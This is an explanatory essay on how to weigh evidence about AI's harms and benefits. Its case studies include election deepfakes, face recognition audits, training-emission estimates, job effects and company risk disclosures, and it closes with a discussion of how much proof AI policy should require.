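In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that, in the words of *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), "both needs and feeds on hype". A company says its product can read minds or control behaviour, and the critic agrees but calls this terrible instead of wonderful. Such criticism may do the company little harm, since a system that can control people would appeal to advertisers. Lazar accuses Shoshana Zuboff, a prominent critic of technology companies, of this mistake. She warned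 that such companies would turn people into puppets, although research has found that targeted advertising has modest effects, if any.

*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) explains how criti-hype can lead to bad law. Some companies sell software that supposedly detects people's emotions. A critic who believes the software works might campaign to stop the police from using it on protesters. Even if the campaign succeeded, the ban would suggest that the software works, and employers could still use it on job applicants, who can lose jobs precisely because it does not work. According to the paper, early drafts of the EU's AI Act focused on mass emotional manipulation until campaigners redirected attention to harms already occurring.

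Vinsel has since made a related complaint in a 2024 essay. According to the National Education Policy Center's summary, *Start Where the Pain Is*, he accuses academics of condemning the damage technology does and then studying the latest hyped invention, which few people use and which has not yet hurt anyone.

Whether a critic has fallen for hype depends on what the technology can do. It was a mistake to believe the sellers of emotion detectors, but the claims of language model developers were often right, and some critics wrongly doubted them.

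### The same charge against AI safety and AI's benefits

AI ethicists often call other people's claims speculative. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and hundreds of industry leaders signed it. The sociologist Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, a co-author of the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, responded in Scientific American with *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They argued that the real threats were wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography and discrimination, and that companies used "imaginary scenarios" to misdirect regulators.

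Several harms on their list are well documented, but their account of the technology has held up less well. They wrote that language models cannot reason and compared them to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers to questions. AI's gold-medal results in mathematics have since undermined that view. This removes one reason for dismissing the idea that AI will endanger humanity, though it does not prove the idea. As Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, the evidence on risks from future capabilities comes from models of what might happen, controlled experiments and theory. Such evidence is weaker than a court record, but there can be no court records of harm from systems that do not yet exist.

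Dan McQuillan, a lecturer at Goldsmiths in London, wrote in *Predicted benefits, proven harms* (2023) that AI's "social benefits are still speculative, but the harms have been empirically demonstrated". At least one benefit is no longer speculative, since the Therabot chatbot relieved depression in a randomised trial. His comparison should also hold benefits and harms to the same standard. If one wrongful arrest is enough to demonstrate a harm, one patient whom AI helped is enough to demonstrate a benefit, and neither case shows whether AI does more good than harm overall.

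### Did early warnings prevent discrimination?

In *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics* (2026), Kieron O'Hara, an emeritus fellow at the University of Southampton, defends the claim that the harms are real but minor. He places bias among the "non-serious problems", regarding it as a practical matter of poor data, and considers biases that nobody designed to be "statistically anomalous rather than socially significant". The hospital software is a strong counterexample because its racial bias was both large and unintended.

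Lazar agrees that discrimination by algorithms has been less severe than a reader of the research might have feared, but he thinks this is because people listened to the researchers. They showed early on that careless machine learning would discriminate, developed remedies, and argued against using systems that could not be fixed.

A successful warning and a false alarm can look the same afterwards. In the late 1990s, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting software that stored years as two digits, and little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Italy had done much less than the US and also had few problems, which suggests that some of the money was wasted. But Italian companies used a lot of foreign software whose makers had already corrected it, so they benefited from work done elsewhere.

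Three kinds of evidence could help to tell the two explanations apart:

| Evidence | If the warning worked | If the alarm was false |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of fixes | Errors were high and fell after the warning | Errors were low before anyone responded |
| Places that ignored the warning | They suffered the harm | They did about as well as the others |
| Company records | Tests found serious bias, and staff removed it or dropped the product | Tests found little to fix |

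The timing supports Lazar best in face analysis, where the companies that *Gender Shades* criticised soon improved while two others still did badly. The comparison is weaker because nobody measured those two at the start. In hiring, the apparent reversal in language models' racial bias depends on a single older model, which is too little to show that developers were responding to warnings. The hospital case fits his argument less well, because researchers found the problem and reduced the harm only after the software was in use.

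Some ignored warnings have proved correct, including the legal advice against Robodebt, though that advice was not about bias. British police acted on the findings about their face recognition algorithm and then reversed their decision, but the Home Office has since bought a fairer algorithm. A warning can therefore also take effect later, when a government buys its next system.

Internal records give the most direct evidence, but few are public. Amazon's engineers had noticed by 2015 that their recruiting tool marked down women, three years before the field's main conferences began, so academic research on AI ethics may have contributed little to the company's decision to abandon the tool. Amsterdam's records better support Lazar's view, because advice on fairness led the city to test its welfare model, and the results contributed to the model's cancellation. Workday's tests might be as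 informative, but they are legally privileged.

Lazar's starting point is also uncertain. He gives no figure for the harm that researchers feared or for the harm that occurred. Discrimination may have been modest because of the warnings, it may have been modest even without them, or it may have been larger than anyone has counted. The warnings clearly helped in some cases, but there is not enough evidence to conclude that they helped with algorithmic discrimination as a whole.

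### Election deepfakes

Some predictions were specific enough to check. In January 2024, before elections in dozens of countries, the World Economic Forum called misinformation the world's most severe short-term risk and said that AI was amplifying it. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had predicted that AI would not cause a misinformation apocalypse. After the US election, they examined all 78 cases in *WIRED* magazine's worldwide list and published the results in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*.

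In *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier quotes their main findings that half of the uses were not deceptive and that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to produce without AI. They recommend studying why people want misinformation rather than how others supply it, and O'Hara likewise attributes the problem to excess demand.

Kapoor and Narayanan were testing their own prediction, and a list compiled by journalists leaves out fakes that nobody noticed. But a flood of deepfakes would have been hard to miss. Some individual cases were serious. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary.

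*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers an explanation for the limited deception. Political consultants, influencers and other creators tended to make their use of AI obvious, or to use it to promote a candidate instead of attacking one, because this reduced their legal and reputational risks. If so, the forecasts may have been wrong partly because people feared being caught, and the publicity about deepfakes may have added to that fear. Lazar's argument about discrimination has the same ambiguity.

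Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, used a detector to find fakes rather than relying on journalists. They ran it on images from 187,778 posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit. It classified 5.9% of the election-related images as deepfakes, with a higher share among right-leaning accounts (9.2%) than left-leaning ones (3.9%). If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of genuine images, those errors would account for about a sixth of the 5.9%. Most of the deepfakes were harmless or had nothing to do with politics, and harmful ones received only 0.1% of all views on X. The share of views is more important for judging the forecast than the share of images, although views do not measure how many voters changed their minds. Realistic fakes were less common but attracted more engagement, so better tools could make the problem worse.

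By the 2026 US elections, AI had become a routine campaign tool. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) reports growing use by candidates, some of it undisclosed, and cites a Wesleyan Media Project estimate that campaigns had spent nearly $80 million on broadcasting AI ads. That figure does not measure deception, since an AI-made picture of a candidate's factory visit may not mislead anyone. AI has spread through politics as some people predicted, but the studies of 2024 and 2025 do not support the prediction that deceptive deepfakes would overwhelm elections.

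### Entry-level jobs

It is too early to judge forecasts of job losses from AI. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. O'Hara calls the claim that AI will replace jobs "persistent yet so far unproven", and points out that railways could have replaced train drivers 50 years ago but did not.

The best-known evidence of damage comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. They used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. Since late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment among older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

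Humlum and Vestergaard found more reassuring results in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They surveyed Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records. Chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or hours, and the data ruled out an average effect of more than 2%. Hanna and Bender claim that employers lay people off and rehire them on lower pay to correct a machine's output. The Danish results are evidence against this being common in the occupations studied.

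Evidence from 2026 is mixed too. Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment but some signs of lower demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. A study Anthropic published in March found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers but tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people.

These results conflict less than they seem to. If workers under 26 make up a tenth of an occupation and their number falls by 13%, total employment in that occupation falls by only 1.3%. A study of people who already have jobs can also miss people who were never hired.

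It is harder to tell whether AI caused the fall. The sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and technology companies' excessive hiring during the pandemic could also have contributed. The Stanford economists allowed for shocks that affected all of a company's staff equally, but a company with too many programmers might stop recruiting junior ones even without AI. Comparing similar companies that adopted AI at different times would help separate its effect from these other causes.

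### Acting early or waiting for proof

Governments have to decide what to do while researchers look for such comparisons. Bengio and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma, in which early action may entrench useless measures but delay may leave people unprotected. Frank and Klincewicz describe a similar but older problem, the Collingridge dilemma, named after a 1980 book by David Collingridge, in which a new technology is easy to control before its effects are known but hard to control afterwards.

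Whether to act now or wait for more evidence depends partly on the cost of a safeguard and the damage expected without it. Suppose a safeguard costs £10 million a year, and without it there is a 10% chance that a system will do £200 million of damage in a year. Waiting a year would cost £20 million on average, so acting would be cheaper. If the possible damage were only £40 million, waiting would cost £4 million on average and would be better, provided that the year produced useful evidence. This calculation is less reliable when nobody can estimate the probability, and it doesn't account for who pays. A software company may pay for the safeguard, while the damage falls on benefit claimants.

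Lazar thinks early action makes the most sense when a technology is improving fast, companies can put discoveries into use quickly, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people can influence those outcomes. He argues that AI meets all four conditions. A company can deliver a new model to millions of users in a software update, so the time between discovering a fault and exposing the public to it can be very short.

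Early action can also fail. California passed laws against deceptive election deepfakes in 2024, and a federal judge struck down two of them the following year, one because it violated free speech. Some measures avoid much of the dilemma because they are inexpensive, easy to reverse and produce evidence. For example, if police had to record every face recognition search, they could still use the technology, and the records would provide the missing total needed to calculate how often searches lead to wrongful arrests.

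### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

Nordmann treats ethical concern as a scarce resource, and so does the argument that fear of extinction takes attention away from harms that AI is already causing. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" for roughly this reason. *Big bang, low bar* disputes that demand. Lazar replies that attention is not a fixed quantity, and that whether one cause takes it from another is an empirical question.

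Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the US and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read either no headlines or five news headlines about AI's threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits. Participants then rated risks including bias, misinformation and job losses.

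In the first experiment, the extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They also raised the belief that AI could cause immediate harms by 0.18 points, whereas distraction would have lowered it. In the second experiment, people who read the headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so at the usual 5% threshold they could expect three or four false positives by chance alone. After they corrected for this, the drop just missed statistical significance. The third and largest experiment did not reproduce the drop. The rating there was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

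The experiments are good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people forget present harms. In all conditions, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophic ones. But they read only a few headlines, once, and answered immediately afterwards, so the results may not apply to people exposed to years of news coverage.

Present harms may be the better subject for campaigners. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health, while warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. Some of the researchers work for organisations that run such campaigns, so they have practical experience but also a stake in the subject.

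None of this settles whether talk of extinction risk distracts governments and funders. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas make documented harms less visible, and notes that experiments on individuals leave this possibility open. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the related claim that talk of extinction attracts hype and investment to AI and so distracts from its harms. It suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT both caused the investment and made people worry about where AI was heading.

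To find out whether fear of extinction has drawn money or political attention away from research on present harms, researchers would have to compare grants, staff and legislative agendas before and after events such as the 2023 statement. They would also have to account for the effects of ChatGPT's release a few months before the statement.

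## How can a reader tell research on AI harms from advocacy?

Research differs from advocacy in its method, not in whether the author has a cause. A reader should consider whether the result could have contradicted the author's position and whether anyone else can check it. Knowing who paid for a study mainly helps a reader decide which parts to examine most closely.

### Six questions to ask of a study

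- Did the researchers fix the question before they saw the answer? If not, they may have made many comparisons and reported only the one that chance made striking.
- What is the denominator? Thirty errors in 500 searches and thirty in five million are very different results.
- How does the system compare with the people or older software it would replace?
- Can outsiders get the data? ProPublica published its data on COMPAS, which is how another researcher came to find a mistake in them.
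- Did the authors report results that weaken their case?
- What did they do when somebody found an error?

The choice of denominator alone can make an error rate look reassuring or alarming. Comparitech, a technology review site, reports that London's police put the error rate of their face recognition cameras at one in 1,000, while University of Essex researchers put it at 81%. The police divided the number of wrong matches by the number of people whose faces the cameras scanned, and the researchers divided it by the number of matches the system reported. Comparitech considers the police figure misleading, but both figures can be accurate, as in the welfare office example.

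Some evidence doesn't need to pass every test. The ACLU's list of wrongful arrests proves that the arrests happened, even though it has no denominator. A study that fails a test may still be right, but readers have less reason to believe it.

### Amazon and the members of Congress

In July 2018 the ACLU was campaigning against police use of face recognition. *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) describes how the organisation loaded 25,000 public arrest photographs into Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service, and searched them for every member of Congress. In the test, which cost $12.33, the software wrongly matched 28 of the 535 members with people who had been arrested.

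Nearly 40% of the false matches were people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. That implies an error rate of about 10% for members of colour (11 of 107) and 4% for white members (17 of 428). If the errors had been random, a share this high would have occurred in fewer than two tests in a hundred.

Amazon objected that the ACLU had left the confidence threshold at its default of 80%. A spokesperson said this setting was fine for pictures of hot dogs or chairs, but that the company advised police to use at least 95% (Route Fifty, *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems*, 2018). A day later, Amazon recommended 99% for police work, with a human reviewing the results (Wood, *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, 2018). Amazon also reran the test against a much larger set of faces and reported no false matches.

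The ACLU answered that Amazon had changed its advice twice in 48 hours. The ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test* also points to a guide that Amazon wrote with an Oregon sheriff's office in 2017. The guide set the threshold for searching arrest photographs at 85%.

Comparitech repeated the experiment almost two years later with four sets of 25,000 arrest photographs, and averaged the results.

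| Test | Politicians searched for | False matches at 80% | False matches at a higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACLU, US Congress | 535 | 28 | not tested |
| Amazon's rerun, US Congress | 535 | not given | 0 at 99% |
| Comparitech, US Congress | 530 | 32 | 0 at 95% |
| Comparitech, UK Parliament | 1,429 | 73 | 0 at 95% |

(Comparitech gives its American error rate as 13%, but 32 out of 530 is 6%. A reader can catch the slip because the site states both numbers.)

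Amazon was right that the result depended on the threshold, but the ACLU had used Amazon's default setting. Following Amazon's own guide would not have solved the problem either. In Comparitech's test, 12 politicians had false matches with scores of 90% or more, all of which would have passed a threshold of 85%. Comparitech also cites a Gizmodo report that police could choose their own thresholds and did not always follow Amazon's recommendation.

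The ACLU stated how many politicians it tested and which settings it used, which allowed Amazon to reply. But it did not publish its photographs, and it reported results at only one threshold. Amazon also chose a single threshold, one at which its product made no false matches. A stricter threshold misses more genuine matches, and neither the ACLU nor Comparitech could measure how many, because they had not put other photographs of the politicians in the database. The National Physical Laboratory's later test of the British police algorithm avoided this dispute by publishing both false and missed matches at several thresholds.

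Snow ends by asking Congress for a moratorium on police use of the technology. The 28 false matches support part of that argument. Snow also argues that face surveillance could deter people from protesting or practising their religion, and a perfectly accurate system might deter them even more.

### Did the companies in *Gender Shades* improve?

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the *Gender Shades* test on newer versions of the three companies' software and added software from Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between each program's error rates for the groups it handled worst and best.

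| Company | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 |

All three original companies released new versions within seven months. Their error rates fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 points for darker-skinned women, and by between 5.7 and 8.3 points overall. The companies did not have the test photographs, but the first paper explained how to rebuild the set, and IBM made its own version. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, against 17% in the audit. It counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%, so the choice of threshold again changed the result.

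Amazon rejected the audit in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. It objected mainly that the audit tested gender classification, not face recognition, which uses different technology and training data. That is correct, but Amazon also sold the gender classification that the audit tested.

Amazon also complained that the researchers had tested an old version of its software and had not disclosed their confidence threshold. Amazon updated the software in November 2018, three months after the test. An audit covers a product only as it was when tested, so the update was a reason to test again but did not make the August figures wrong.

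Amazon tested its software on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and AWS reports no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. Its post does not give the error rates or a separate result for darker-skinned women. If the software had still been wrong about 31% of the African American women, Amazon would have seen about 300 errors among them. Publishing the actual number of errors for this group would have answered the audit far better than the general statement did.

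Raji and Buolamwini had criticised the industry in public, yet their main result was that the companies they had criticised did much better. Their audit reused the earlier test and compared each of those companies' results with its earlier ones. But there were no 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named in the earlier audit, so the results do not show how much of the improvement was due to naming the companies.

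### Five cars, and how a number travels

In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum estimated the carbon emissions from developing language software in several ways. Their estimates ranged from 26 pounds of carbon dioxide for one training run to 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) for neural architecture search, in which a computer tries out many designs to find a good one. The higher figure is about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes, including fuel.

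The press presented the highest figure as typical. An *MIT Technology Review* headline, reproduced in JPT's *Training a Single Artificial-Intelligence Model Can Emit as Much Carbon*, applied it to training "a single" model. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) traces the figure's spread to a tweet by one of the original paper's authors that showed the table without the context specialists would have known.

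The figure was also 88 times too high for the search itself, as mentioned earlier. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) traces most of the error to Strubell and her co-authors' assumption that the search tested full-size models, when Google's engineers had used a small stand-in task.

The misquotation was a much bigger mistake than the miscalculation. A search happens once, and developers can then train the resulting design many times. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, calculate that training the model once emitted 2.4 kilograms, so quoting 284 tonnes for it overstated the emissions by a factor of about 120,000. They compare this to overstating the emissions from building a car by a factor of 100, then using that figure for the emissions from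 driving one. Fortune (2023) still gave the five-cars figure for "a single AI model" more than two years after the first correction.

The researchers themselves behaved well. Patterson and his colleagues called the error understandable because Google had not published the data needed to avoid it. They also thanked Strubell for suggestions on their first paper. Strubell later co-wrote *Misinformation by Omission*, which explains how people had misread her most famous number.

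By then the 2019 five-cars estimate had become too low for many large models. Google reported emissions of about 1,248 tonnes for its Gemma models, and Meta reported 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 family, which is 40 times the estimate. A reader who learned only that the estimate was wrong could easily conclude that training large models emits very little.

Google's researchers also predicted in 2022 that total emissions from training would level off and then shrink within the decade if everyone adopted efficient practices. Emissions from single training runs have grown, from an estimated 552 tonnes for GPT-3 in 2020 to 8,930 tonnes for Llama 3.1 405B. This growth doesn't refute the forecast, which was conditional and covered the whole field, but it shows why a fall in emissions for one fixed task is a poor guide to total emissions.

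The claim that a ChatGPT request uses ten times as much energy as a Google search has an even weaker basis. Luccioni and colleagues traced it to a 2023 remark by the chairman of Google's parent company, who said that a chatbot exchange "likely" cost ten times as much as a search. Someone then multiplied Google's 2009 figure for the energy used by a search by ten. Of 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use, 53 repeated the result.

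### A thousand times too much water

Karen Hao, the journalist who wrote the *MIT Technology Review* article, made a different kind of mistake in her book *Empire of AI* (2025). She wrote that a data centre Google had proposed for Cerrillos, in Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the town's roughly 88,000 residents. The figure was about 1,000 times too high because of a unit error (WIRED, 2025).

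A reader could have used the book's own numbers to spot the problem. Google's plan allowed for 169 litres a second, which is 14.6 million litres a day, or about 166 litres for each resident. If that were a thousand times what residents use, each would be using less than a glass of water a day for drinking, cooking and washing.

Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organisation (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), found the error. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, he estimates that the data centre uses about 0.22 times as much water as the city, which would make the original figure 4,500 times too high. Masley had spent months disputing claims about AI's environmental damage, so he also had a position to defend, but the original figure's units were wrong regardless of his views.

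Hao thanked him publicly and announced a correction to the Chilean figure, as well as a correction and clarifications to a paragraph on AI's total projected water use (Hao, 2025). Her response passes the last of the six tests, although the book had failed an easy check before publication. The corrected figure still gives reason for local concern, because a single site may use up to as much water as a whole town in a country short of drinking water.

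### What companies tell investors

Companies' claims about AI deserve the same questions. The Boston Consulting Group wrote in 2021 that AI could cut global greenhouse gas emissions by 5% to 10% by 2030, and repeated the figure in a 2023 report that Google had commissioned. Luccioni and colleagues found only the consultancy's experience with its clients behind the figure, and no detailed calculation. It therefore has less support than the 2019 carbon estimate, which included enough of its working for others to find the mistakes.

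Statements to investors are a better test of what companies admit, because a false one can bring legal liability. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?*, from November 2026, compares these disclosures with recorded AI incidents. The researchers collected 9,001 incidents and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. For 1,901 of the incidents, they found filings from both before and after the event.

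In 950 of these cases, about half, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. In 845, it disclosed the risk both times. In 99, it added the risk only after the incident, and in seven it dropped a risk it had previously disclosed.

Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as software errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. For example, Google's parent company, Alphabet, disclosed in its filings the type of risk involved when the Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%.

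Companies seldom report results that hurt them. They disclosed the incident itself in only 33 of the 1,901 cases, and usually described the risk as something that might happen. But the share of incidents with no matching risk disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

The study does well on the six questions. The researchers wrote their coding rules before labelling the incidents and released the data. A language model did most of the labelling, and its labels on 100 incidents scored 0.92 out of 1 for agreement with a human's. The researchers also tried looser definitions of a match. With seven broad risk categories instead of 24 narrow ones, 42% of incidents still had no matching disclosure, and 26% had none even when a warning about any AI harm counted as a match.

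Securities law bases disclosure on what matters to investors, so an undisclosed harm is not evidence of a cover-up. The sample also excludes private companies such as OpenAI. The researchers argue that companies should also have to disclose harms to the public, even when these cost the company nothing. This recommendation is advocacy, and a reader who thinks securities law should serve only investors can reject it and still rely on the counts.

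### Can the choice of what to measure be neutral?

The law's focus on investors shows that choosing what to count can determine which harms people see. Some critics conclude that neutral research is impossible. In their view, a scientist who measures false arrests but not solved crimes has already decided what matters, and calling the result objective only hides that decision.

The usual reply, associated with the sociologist Max Weber, is that researchers' values can influence which questions they study without determining the answers. The carbon dispute supports this view. Strubell and Google's engineers had different reasons to care about the emissions of one neural architecture search, but they could agree on what to measure and which assumptions had been wrong.

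The philosopher Richard Rudner raised a harder objection in 1953. He argued that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough, and the answer should depend on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more proof that a drug is safe than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report how probable each one is and let others decide what to do.

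Jeffrey's advice works well for face recognition, where a laboratory can publish the errors at every threshold and leave the choice of threshold to police or lawmakers. It works less well for a word such as "harm", because researchers must decide what the word covers before they can count anything. They can at least publish their definition, so that someone with different values can recount using a different one.

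Weber's reply also covers only one study at a time. A hundred accurate papers on AI's harms and none on its benefits would give a distorted picture, as would the reverse, and no test of an individual paper can detect the distortion. The remedy is for people with different interests to choose the research questions, and for readers to look for what nobody has measured.

### How much proof should a law need?

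Lawmakers cannot follow Jeffrey's advice, since they have to decide whether to act. Bommasani and colleagues argue in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that AI policy should rest on scientific understanding instead of hype. They also want policy to produce better evidence, for example by encouraging tests before a model's release, monitoring harm afterwards and protecting outside researchers who test models in good faith.

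Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agree that evidence is essential but warn that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks. They compare the present debate to those over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when industries called for more research as a way to delay regulation. A tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product". Companies also control much of the evidence about AI, so requiring critics to prove harm first rewards companies for withholding that evidence. The paper proposes 15 regulatory goals that would bring out more evidence, including incident reports, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers.

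The tobacco comparison shows that demands for proof can be insincere, but not that they are insincere in any particular case. People can also use weak evidence to promote legislation. For example, a press release for a US Senate bill repeated the mistaken claim about a flood of AI-made child abuse images.

Both papers favour rules that produce evidence, so they disagree mainly about how much proof other rules need. Demanding proof before requiring companies to publish data can be circular. According to Luccioni and colleagues, 84% of the text that passed through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many language models, in May 2025 went to models whose makers had released no usable information about the models' environmental impact. If a government needed proof of high emissions before it could make those companies disclose them, it would need figures that only the companies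 have.
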